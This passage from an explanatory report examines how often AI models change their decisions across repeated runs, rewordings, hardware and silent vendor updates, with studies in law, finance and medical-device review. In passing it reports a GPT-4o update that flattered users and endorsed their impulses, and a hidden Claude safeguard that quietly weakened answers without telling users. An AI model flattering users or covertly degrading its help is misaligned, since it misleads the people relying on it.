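Sarah Riman and colleagues at NIST, the FBI and ESR, a New Zealand research institute, measured this effect in a study published in 2024. Three laboratories analysed the same files with the same software version and settings, but with different seeds and computers. The computers made no difference, so all the variation came from the random draws. The difference between a ratio of 3 million and one of 5 million would hardly matter to a jury, but the difference between 0.8 and 1.3 would, because it changes which explanation the evidence favours.

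The choice of program can matter far more. William Thompson described a US federal case in 2023 in which two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, analysed the same evidence. Both results favoured the explanation that a particular person had not contributed to the sample, but the ratio in favour of it was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population. Fixing the seeds would have made each result repeatable, but the two would still have differed widely.

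The comparison with copilots is imperfect. The DNA programs use random numbers to estimate a quantity that their statistical model defines exactly, and a longer run brings the estimate closer to that quantity. A copilot's sampled answer is a single draw, and a longer answer doesn't approach any such quantity. An organisation could narrow the difference by running the copilot many times and using the share of runs that reach each verdict as the output, because those shares stabilise as the number of runs grows.

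### Human reviewers disagree too

Supporters of validation often compare variable software with the people it would assist or replace. In a comparison Ellen Voorhees of NIST published in 2000, several trained assessors judged the same documents for relevance to the same search topics. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors considered relevant, both chose only 42% to 49%.

Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot found even less overlap in a legal setting in 2010. Two teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a government investigation of a merger. They agreed on about 70% of all the documents, but on only 28% of those that at least one team thought the company should hand over. The first figure is higher because it includes the documents both teams rejected, many of them easy cases.

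These studies measured agreement on relevance, and reviewers may agree more or less often on privilege. Still, the studies weaken the case for demanding perfect repeatability from software when the alternative is a person who might decide differently next week. The draft Annex 22 says that a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of that process, so they would first have to test their own staff.

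A person who checks a model's answers needs testing as well. As Bhandari explains, the draft lets manufacturers test a model less if an operator makes the final decision, but they must then monitor the operator's performance as they would for any manual task. Drapeau would approve a reviewer only for a particular system, version and task, and would plant errors, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, to see whether the reviewer catches them under realistic time pressure. This is more demanding than a general course on AI, and it addresses people's tendency to trust fluent answers, which weakens human oversight.

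Review also has to happen. According to Drapeau, the US Food and Drug Administration sent a manufacturer a warning letter in April 2026 that criticised it for using AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality staff.

### Estimating what a document review missed

Technology-assisted review in US litigation is an example of validation by error rate. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or not, and a program learns from the labels to sort the rest. A federal court in New York approved the method in 2012 in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. The documents the program finds can depend on which ones the lawyers labelled first, so a second review that starts with different documents may produce a somewhat different set.

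The usual check is an estimate of recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review found. Suppose the review found 4,500 relevant documents and discarded 100,000 others. The lawyers draw a random sample from the discarded documents and read it. If 0.5% of the sample is relevant, the review probably missed about 500 documents:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{4{,}500}{4{,}500 + 0.005 \times 100{,}000} = \frac{4{,}500}{5{,}000} = 90\%$$

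The recall estimate depends on the sample and on the person who reads it. If the lawyers read 2,000 documents and find 10 relevant ones, the 95% confidence interval for the discarded set runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so recall could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. A reader who finds all 10 but wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant will report about 30, which triples the estimate of missed documents to 1,500 and lowers estimated recall to 75%.

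Recall is calculated the same way for a fixed classifier, a sampled copilot or a team of contract attorneys, which makes it a fair way to compare them. But two reviews with 90% recall can miss different documents, so a party that needs one particular email can't tell from the recall figure whether a review found it.

### What an error rate means for one person

This is a serious problem when each case concerns a person. Suppose a lender has shown that its assistant wrongly refuses only 3% of creditworthy applicants. A refused applicant learns from this that such mistakes are uncommon, but not whether her own refusal was one. US credit law also entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal, which an error rate can't supply.

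One answer is to let her appeal to a person who reviews the file from scratch. The new decision can be sound even if nobody can explain the first one. That helps only the applicants who appeal, and it works best if the second reviewer doesn't see the assistant's answer before reading the file. Validation can also help some applicants get a second look. If the lender publishes error rates for different groups, a self-employed applicant might find that the assistant is wrong about self-employed people three times as often as about others, which would be a good argument for reviewing her file again.

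The lender could also run each application many times before deciding. If the assistant refuses an applicant in 98 of 100 runs, chance has little effect on the result. If it refuses another in 55 of 100, the result of a single run would depend largely on chance, and a person should decide. One greedy answer would not give the lender this information, but 100 runs take 100 times as much computation.

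Neither applicant would know what to change before applying again. In a close case, testing each fact in the file would take hundreds of runs, as with the edited email. With a simple fixed classifier, a reviewer can read the answer directly from the weights.

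## How often repeated runs change a decision

The choice between these positions depends partly on how often a rerun would change a decision. Few organisations would give up a more capable model to prevent one changed decision in 100,000, but most appeals bodies would reject a rate of one in ten. Researchers have compared repeated runs in finance, law and medical-device regulation. Some counted changes in wording, which are far more common than changes in decisions.

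### The IBM finance study

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran five language models on three tasks that resemble work in a bank. In the first, the models answered questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, using retrieved passages. In the second, they wrote short client messages in a fixed format with a required disclaimer. In the third, they turned plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the share of identical outputs, first at zero and then at 0.2.

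| Model | Document questions | Client messages | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75%, 56% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56%, 25% | 88%, 88% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 31% |

At temperature zero, the two smallest models repeated their output exactly every time. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, repeated its output in only 12.5% of runs, or two in 16, on every task. The two mid-sized models always repeated their SQL, but their answers to the document questions varied.

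Khatchadourian and Franco concluded that larger models are less consistent, and sorted the models into tiers accordingly. They considered models with 7 to 8 billion parameters suitable for all regulated tasks, and those with 40 to 70 billion suitable only for structured output such as SQL. They labelled the 120-billion tier "non-compliant" and attributed its variation to the model's architecture. Both work at IBM, which makes Granite, one of the two models in the top tier.

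The difference between the top and bottom models is too large to be chance, but the study provides little evidence that size explains it.

### Whether size explains the difference

An output counted as changed if a single character differed. A SQL query with a renamed column would count as changed even if it returned the same figures. Khatchadourian and Franco also defined a test for changed facts, which looks for different citations or figures more than 5% apart, but they assigned the tiers by whether the text was identical.

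The models also differed in more than size. Qwen ran on a local machine, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service. GPT-OSS-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, so rounding can send a token to different experts. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for each token, fewer than Qwen2.5-7B does. It also stores its expert weights at about 4 bits per parameter. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, which gives near-ties between candidate tokens more chances to change the text.

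The model's results barely changed with temperature, which is odd for a model whose variation came from sampling. Server load could explain this. The service may also have accepted the temperature setting but ignored it, as OpenRouter did with OpenAI's reasoning models.

Larger models can repeat their output exactly when they use batch-invariant routines, as the 235-billion-parameter model in the Feynman experiment did. Khatchadourian and Franco cite that experiment in their introduction. vLLM's batch-invariant mode now supports GPT-OSS-120B itself.

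A better test of the cause keeps the same model and changes only how the server runs it. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, did this with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. Eight programs running at once sent the server 70 prompts, five times each. With batch invariance switched on, all 350 replies matched those from an earlier run that handled one request at a time. With it switched off, the reply varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, and the decision changed on five. Suzuki's company built the repeatable system and so has an interest in this result, but the result agrees with what Thinking Machines Lab found.

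A bank choosing among those five services in 2025 could have used the IBM results. They don't justify a rule against large models.

### What sixteen identical runs can prove

The perfect scores of the small models also need some caution. Suppose each run has a probability $d$ of differing from the usual output. The probability that $n$ independent runs all match is $(1-d)^n$. The largest $d$ that is still compatible with $n$ matching runs, at 95% confidence, makes that probability 5%:

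$$(1-d)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 16 runs, $d$ is 17%, so a model that gave a different output in about one run out of six would still have a 5% chance of giving matching outputs in all 16. An organisation that wants to show that the rate of different outputs is below 1% needs 299 matching runs.

Those runs also have to cover the conditions the system will meet. An engineer who sends 299 requests in a row to an idle server learns very little about a busy one. Khatchadourian and Franco varied the load on Qwen, and its output at temperature zero stayed the same with one, four or sixteen requests at once.

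In a later study, the same Qwen model did change some of its decisions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, tested models as agents with software tools for looking up information, using 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and 50 invented errors in financial data. Qwen ran eight times on each case, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. All eight decisions agreed on every alert, but on only 47 of the 50 data errors.

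*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) reports an average agreement of 99.625% for these runs, or three decisions in 800 that differed from the majority. At that rate, a test of 16 runs would show no differing decision 94% of the time. In one of the three cases, Qwen quarantined a faulty record seven times and repaired it automatically once, calling the same five tools in the same order each time. These labels are somewhat uncertain because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the model's reply.

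The same tests included GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, on the same local software as Qwen. Its eight decisions on each item all agreed for 86% of the alerts and 84% of the data errors. It uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, about half as many as Qwen. Khatchadourian is now much more cautious than in the 2025 tiers, saying that the comparison can't separate the effects of model family, prompts, software and provider settings because they all varied together.

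Small models can still be very consistent on simple work. In *DFAH-Bench*, two newer models running locally, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, compared pairs of financial records in four fixed steps. They repeated their decisions, text and tool calls exactly in all 792 usable runs.

### Calculating a flip rate

Suppose a system gives its usual decision on a case with probability $p$. Two runs disagree if the first gives the usual decision and the second doesn't, or the reverse. Each of these has a probability of $p(1-p)$, so

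$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.9, two runs disagree 18% of the time. This is nearly twice $1 - p$, which is 10%, because either run can be the one that differs. If $p$ is 0.99, they disagree about 2% of the time.

The flip rate of a whole system is the average of this figure over all its cases. A flip rate of 2% could mean that every case has a $p$ of 0.99, or that 96% of cases never change and the other 4% have a $p$ of 0.5. The second system is much easier to manage, because a firm that can identify the 4% can send those cases to a person.

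Real systems seem to be closer to the second kind. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had language models judge which of two replies to a prompt was better, repeating each comparison ten times at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts on one set of prompts. On the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, so roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all the flips. Its overall ranking of the ten systems it was judging barely changed, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the flips.

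*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same concentration in Jev, a hosted model that returns a choice and a probability instead of free text. Over five passes through a set of grading decisions, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in all of those cases the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. The exact probability changed in at least 64% of cases, so a firm that required identical probabilities would reject the system for differences that rarely change the verdict.

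Studies also differ in how many runs they use, which makes their main figures hard to compare. When $p$ is 0.9, the chance that a case's runs disagree is 18% with two runs, 27% with three, 57% with eight and 88% with twenty. A study that counts a case as "unstable" if any run differs will therefore report more instability when it runs the model more often.

### Hard legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Three other models then had to say which side should win, answering each question twenty times at temperature zero.

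| Model | Questions on which the winner changed at least once in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% |

These are changes of decision but not flip rates, which measure how often two runs disagree. If GPT-4o split 19 to 1 on a question, 10% of the possible pairs of runs disagree, compared with 53% if it split 10 to 10. GPT-4o's flip rate across all 500 questions must therefore lie between about 4% and 23%, probably in the lower part of that range, because many of its unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest.

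The questions were also unusually hard, since experienced judges had disagreed about every one. The models agreed with the court's majority only 46% to 54% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Most of a law firm's documents are much easier to classify, so these rates of changed answers would overstate the problem in an ordinary privilege review. They are a better guide to disputed documents.

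A lawyer also can't easily predict which questions a model will be unstable on. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, and the correlations between models were weak. Longer questions were no less stable for GPT-4o or Claude. The firm has to run its own model several times to identify the unstable questions.

Courts expect judges to decide by reasons, even in close cases. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cite James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a custody dispute with a coin toss. The comparison is a little unfair because the models do give reasons. But a losing party would understandably complain on learning that the same system would have found for them in nine runs out of twenty.

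### Judge Newsom's thirty answers

Judge Kevin Newsom repeatedly asked chatbots what a legal phrase meant in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. The court followed its earlier decisions and said yes. Newsom agreed that those decisions were binding but thought they were wrong, and he added an opinion about the chatbots' answers.

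Newsom asked Claude twice in a row for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and got two slightly different answers, which at first "spooked" him. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, using a new chat every time. The answers varied in length, structure and examples, but all 30 described some tangible force, such as a hand, a rope or a locked door. Newsom came to see the variation as a point in the models' favour, because ordinary people surveyed would also word the same idea differently.

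These models would have failed completely by the standard of the IBM study, although the substance of their answers never changed. Two of the models Newsom used, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also tested in the study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, where they changed sides on many questions. The difference is mostly due to the task. Newsom asked for a widely agreed definition, and noted that other researchers had asked models to apply such a definition to the facts and reach a result. Ten matching answers are also weak evidence that a model's answer is stable, because they are compatible with a different answer in up to 26% of runs.

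Even small differences between runs can matter when the answer is a number. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court got slightly different sums from Copilot on different computers.

### Models in use in 2026

Repeated runs still change decisions in newer models. In October 2026, Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through its developer's own interface and a cloud platform, on public documents about blood glucose meters. The task was to decide whether a document satisfied a requirement and to quote the evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each service five times in a day. In the table, the first figure is for the developer's interface and the second is for the cloud platform.

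| Model | Prompts with a changed decision | Prompts with changed evidence | Prompts with any change in the reply | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 14, 11 | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 52, 61 | 0%, 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4, 0 | 11, 1 | 31, 2 | 3.4%, 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6, 10 | 11, 15 | 70, 70 | 4.6%, 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11, 10 | 23, 28 | 70, 70 | 8.1%, 8.0% |
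| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13, 14 | 42, 42 | 70, 70 | 9.1%, 10.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14, 18 | 20, 25 | 70, 70 | 10.3%, 13.7% |

Four of the models changed their wording on every prompt but changed their decisions on a quarter of the prompts or fewer. The evidence they cited changed more often than their decisions and less often than their wording. Changes in evidence deserve more attention than changes in wording, because if a model returns "satisfied" twice but cites a different study each time, a reviewer has a different source to check on each run.

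One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" in one run, citing the precision tests, and "not satisfied" in another, citing tests of interference from other substances. In the other three runs, it answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met. Suzuki didn't measure which answer was right.

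Most of these services don't allow a temperature of zero, so ordinary sampling probably explains much of the variation. When Suzuki turned down the models' reasoning, decisions changed on more prompts in seven of the eight services that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna, accessed through OpenAI's own interface, the number rose from 14 prompts to 42. Reasoning may bring separate runs back to the same conclusion.

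Model size is again a poor predictor of how often decisions change. Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, changed its decisions slightly more often than the larger Opus 5.5. In Ayyagari's tests, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of verdicts on the prompt set also used for Gemini, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10% across the tests.

These rates come from only five runs per prompt. A prompt with a zero in the table could still be fairly unstable, because five matching runs rule out only rates above 45%. Suzuki also chose requirements for which the model had to find and quote evidence, expecting these to be the hardest to repeat.

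Results were somewhat steadier for contracts. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it, repeating the same request twelve times for each of 30 contracts. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for all 30 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 and Jev for 29, and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24. But some of these unanimous answers were wrong: five of Gemini's 30, five of Claude Sonnet 5's 29, and only two of the 24 from Terra, the least consistent model.

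An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways across runs. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of the 100 invented financial cases. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case gave the most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common sequence of lookups. On one case, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for past repairs under a slightly wrong name in the first run and found nothing. In the next two runs, it found a record of 50 similar cases. It passed the problem to a person all three times, so a log of only its decisions would not show this difference.

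Changing the hardware can flip about as many decisions as sampling does. Suzuki's repeatable system gave identical results on two machines with the same type of GPU. On a different type of GPU, 30 of the 650 assessments with identical prompts (4.6%) received a different label. A second machine with the new GPU reproduced those new labels exactly. A firm that replays an old decision on new hardware could therefore consistently get a different answer from the original.

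Because the rates vary widely with the model, service and task, a firm needs to measure its own. It can run a random sample of 1,000 documents twice, on different days, and count the decisions that differ. If 20 differ, the flip rate is about 2%, and the firm can read those 20 documents to see whether the changes come from close calls or a more serious problem.

### Rewording the question

A model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still answer differently when the question is asked another way. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested this with four fixed models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding. Each model chose the better of two replies to a request. No verdict changed when 100 of these comparisons were repeated exactly, but swapping only the order of the two replies changed the models' choices in many cases.

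| Model | Verdicts changed by repeating (of 100) | Verdicts changed by swapping the order (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 43 |

Rerunning the same inputs would have shown these models to be perfectly consistent, but swapping the order of the replies changed the smallest model's choice about half the time. On a larger set of 534 comparisons, the models chose the correct reply 60% to 69% of the time when the order made no difference, and about half the time when it did. A firm with a deterministic model could therefore find weak decisions by swapping or rephrasing its inputs, without any random sampling.

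Legal questions are open to the same problem. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) wrote nine versions of each of 138 questions about insurance cover. One example comes from a real case in which a court had to consider whether a contractor who installed a trampoline in a family's garden was "landscaping". The versions asked, for instance, whether the insurance covered the contractor, whether it did not, or whether the model agreed with a statement that it did. The researchers compared how likely each possible answer was to be the first word of the reply, so random sampling did not affect the results for the models they ran themselves.

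Fifteen models each answered 138 questions, with nine versions of each question. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question, the model gave both answers at least once. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer to all nine versions of only five questions.

A careful user of a current model faces less risk than this result suggests. Some versions of the question are hard even for people, such as whether the model disagrees that the insurance does not cover the contractor. Several of the models were small or had not been trained to follow instructions, and three gave the same answer to every question in its simplest form. But even without the four most troublesome versions, the answers agreed in only a third of cases. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rephrases the question until the model gives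 the desired answer.

Newer models are less sensitive, but their answers can still change. Zhang and colleagues also varied their twelve requests while keeping the contract and the statement the same. They showed other statements alongside the one that mattered or changed the order of the answers they asked for. With these variations, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer every time on 23 contracts instead of 29, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 27 instead of 30, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 22 instead of 24. Jev stayed at 29. In an earlier part of the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14 of 90 answers when the statement moved from first to last in the list of answers, and 12 of those changes were from right to wrong.

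A firm can prevent some of this by approving one prompt and using it for every document. It may still have to explain why it chose that prompt over an equally reasonable one that would have produced different decisions. It can prepare by testing several prompts on a sample before the review and keeping the results.

The wording of a document can change a compact classifier's answer, even though the classifier takes no question that someone could rephrase. The example classifier adds 0.8 for a phrase asking for advice, and its builders may have listed "please advise" but not "is this all right to send?" Two managers who want the same legal advice would then get different results, and rerunning the classifier would not change either result. The firm can check for this by rewriting a few hundred emails without changing their meaning and counting how many decisions change.

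## Whether a hosted model stays the same over time

A flip rate measures how much a system varies during the test. Over the eighteen months between the law firm's review and the challenge, a vendor can also change what its customers receive without changing the product's name.

The vendor can separately change several parts of the service: the weights, the hidden instructions, the amount of reasoning before an answer, the safety filters, the router that decides which model replies, the document search, and the serving code that does the arithmetic and picks the tokens. The table shows how much of each part a customer can control.

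| Layer | API customer | Copilot customer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can choose a snapshot until the vendor retires it | Can at most pick a model from a menu |
| Hidden instructions | Writes its own | Gets the vendor's, which can change at any time |
| Amount of reasoning | Can usually set it | Gets the vendor's default, sometimes with a few options |
| Safety filters and routing | Can't fix them, but can often log which model replied | Can't fix them and may not learn which model replied |
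| Document search | Can run its own | Controls the files but not the search method |
| Serving code | No control | No control |

### New weights under an old name

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's hidden instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A reviewer who used ChatGPT throughout that week could have worked with the old model, the new model, the new model under different instructions, and then the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

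Sycophancy is a danger in document review because people ask leading questions. If a reviewer types "This looks privileged to me, do you agree?", a sycophantic model will tend to agree. Nobody reading the log later would see anything odd, since the reviewer and the assistant agreed.

OpenAI had tested the update, and both its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI didn't announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it has since promised to announce subtle changes too. Such updates were not rare, as OpenAI had made five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

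OpenAI has continued to update models without changing their names. Its *Model Release Notes* list 2026 updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, which mostly changed tone and readability. The updates to GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant also reached the API.

A date in a model's name is supposed to protect customers from changes to the model, but it did not protect Google's customers in 2025. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` in early April. On 6 May it released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` and began sending requests for the March version to the new one. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in Google's announcement that day, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, that "no action is required to use the improved model". On 26 June Google redirected both names to the finished version, `gemini-2.5-pro`, so the March name had led to three different models in less than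 three months.

Many developers complained about the May version in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, citing much longer waits, broken applications and weaker reasoning. People who are happy with an update rarely start such threads, so the complaints don't show that the model was worse on average. One participant pointed out that Google's documentation warned that preview models could change without notice. The developer who started the thread accepted this, but argued that when Google puts a date in a model's name, it is telling customers they are getting the version from that date.

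One developer in the thread posted the data returned with a reply. The application had requested the March version, but the data listed the May version. A firm that logs the model version listed with each reply would have caught the switch on the first day.

According to posts further down in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, developers later compared the two versions on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero. The outputs were clearly different, so Vertex AI was apparently still running the March model. If so, the same dated name gave customers different models on the same day, depending on which Google service they used.

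Google gave notice of some later redirects. It announced the June redirect of the May version three weeks ahead, but at least one paying customer missed the announcement and asked on the forum why the answers had become worse (*Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*). In February 2026 Google gave eleven days' notice that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview`. On 9 March it redirected that name to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`.

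An error message is better than a redirect for decisions that someone may have to defend. Staff who see an error know at once that they need to choose and test a replacement, whereas after a redirect the system keeps producing decisions that nobody has validated.

### Changes around the weights

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in ChatGPT at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced reasoning time at the Extended setting by mistake, and did not restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, a lawyer who had chosen Extended for a difficult email got less reasoning than before. The answers may also have become less repeatable, since in Suzuki's tests on medical device documents, decisions changed on more prompts in most services when the models reasoned less.

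The service can also switch users to a different model. Since March 2026, paying ChatGPT users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. That month OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to newer models. A reviewer who then repeated a question in an old GPT-5.1 chat would have received an answer from GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

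The clearest comparison between a product and an API comes from Anthropic. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, its programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected Claude Cowork, an assistant for other kinds of work:

- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used less reasoning by default. Anthropic explained this in the product when it made the change.
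- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new hidden instruction limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

The bug could have caused problems in a long document review. After a reviewer's lunch break, the assistant would no longer have had access to its reasons for classifying the morning's emails as it did. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, but Anthropic removed it after running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

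These changes did not affect customers who called the same models through the API. The model names were the same in both places, so recording the model as "Claude Opus 4.6" would not have shown whether an answer came from the altered product or the API. A firm can avoid such changes by building its own review tool on an API, but it then has to write and maintain the instructions itself.

Vendors sometimes hide a filter deliberately. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that made answers to requests about developing advanced language models less effective without telling the user. After an outcry in June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Privilege questions would not have triggered the safeguard, but the only public mention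 of it had been a passage in a long technical document about the model, which few compliance departments would have found.

### Faults in the serving code

Mistakes in the serving code can still affect an API customer who has pinned a snapshot. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 while the weights stayed the same.

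The earliest fault, on 5 August, sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long documents, and the answers were worse. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the original, so a user who asked again to check a strange answer could get another poor one and take the agreement as confirmation.

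Starting on 25 August, a wrong setting caused some of Anthropic's servers to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked a question in English got a few Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, which is an easy kind of mistake to notice.

The third fault was harder to detect. To save time, the server looked for the most probable tokens with an approximate method, and a compiler error sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on the batch size, which operations had run before, and even whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A related fault that Anthropic found in December 2024 is an even bigger problem for anyone who relies on greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token. At a temperature of zero, the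 software occasionally dropped that token.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The rate of misrouting also depended on where customers bought access, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

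A firm that used Sonnet 4 in those weeks can't find out whether a faulty server handled the request behind a particular decision unless Anthropic kept that information and is willing to share it. Repeating the request after the repair would test a system that no longer had the fault. The practical remedy is to run a fixed set of test documents every day, so that the firm can at least identify days with unusual results.

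Anthropic now tells customers that if a stable model ID starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning a snapshot is useful only while the vendor still runs it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires. After that, requests fail. The company has retired five snapshots with 2025 dates in their names:

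| Snapshot | Retired | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219` | 19 February 2026 | 12 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| `claude-opus-4-20250514` | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |

None of them stayed available for the eighteen months between the purchasing manager's email and the challenge. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them publicly available again, but it has set no date, and a court is unlikely to delay a case until then.

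OpenAI's snapshots from the same period have lasted somewhat longer. If the reviewer in May 2025 had used `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, the firm could still send it the email in November 2026, because OpenAI will not shut it down until 14 January 2027. With `o4-mini`, the firm would have been a few weeks too late. The reviewer could not have known the shutdown dates when choosing between them.

OpenAI promises six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, and it may give as little as two weeks for previews. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although they appear to be generally available models. When a model is shut down, the versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own examples are shut down too. OpenAI also set 30 November 2026 as the end date for a feature that stored customers' approved prompts on its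 servers. A firm that kept its only copy there had to move it before then.

Copilot customers usually lose access to a model sooner than API customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, eleven months before its planned shutdown in the API.

Resellers also set their own dates for retiring or upgrading models. Anthropic says it won't retire Claude Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, but *Scheduled for Retirement*, a list the German IT company T-Systems keeps for its customers, gives 30 November 2026. Microsoft's cloud service began upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* from the tracking service Change Radar. A firm should therefore check the dates set by the company it buys from as well as those set by the model's developer.

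Dates can also move. In April 2026 Google Cloud changed the retirement date of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two related models to 16 October.

It has also become harder to tell from a name whether a model is pinned, and not only at Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* listed only one name for the model, `gpt-6-astra`, with no date. A customer who needs a fixed version should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing whether the weights behind that name can change.

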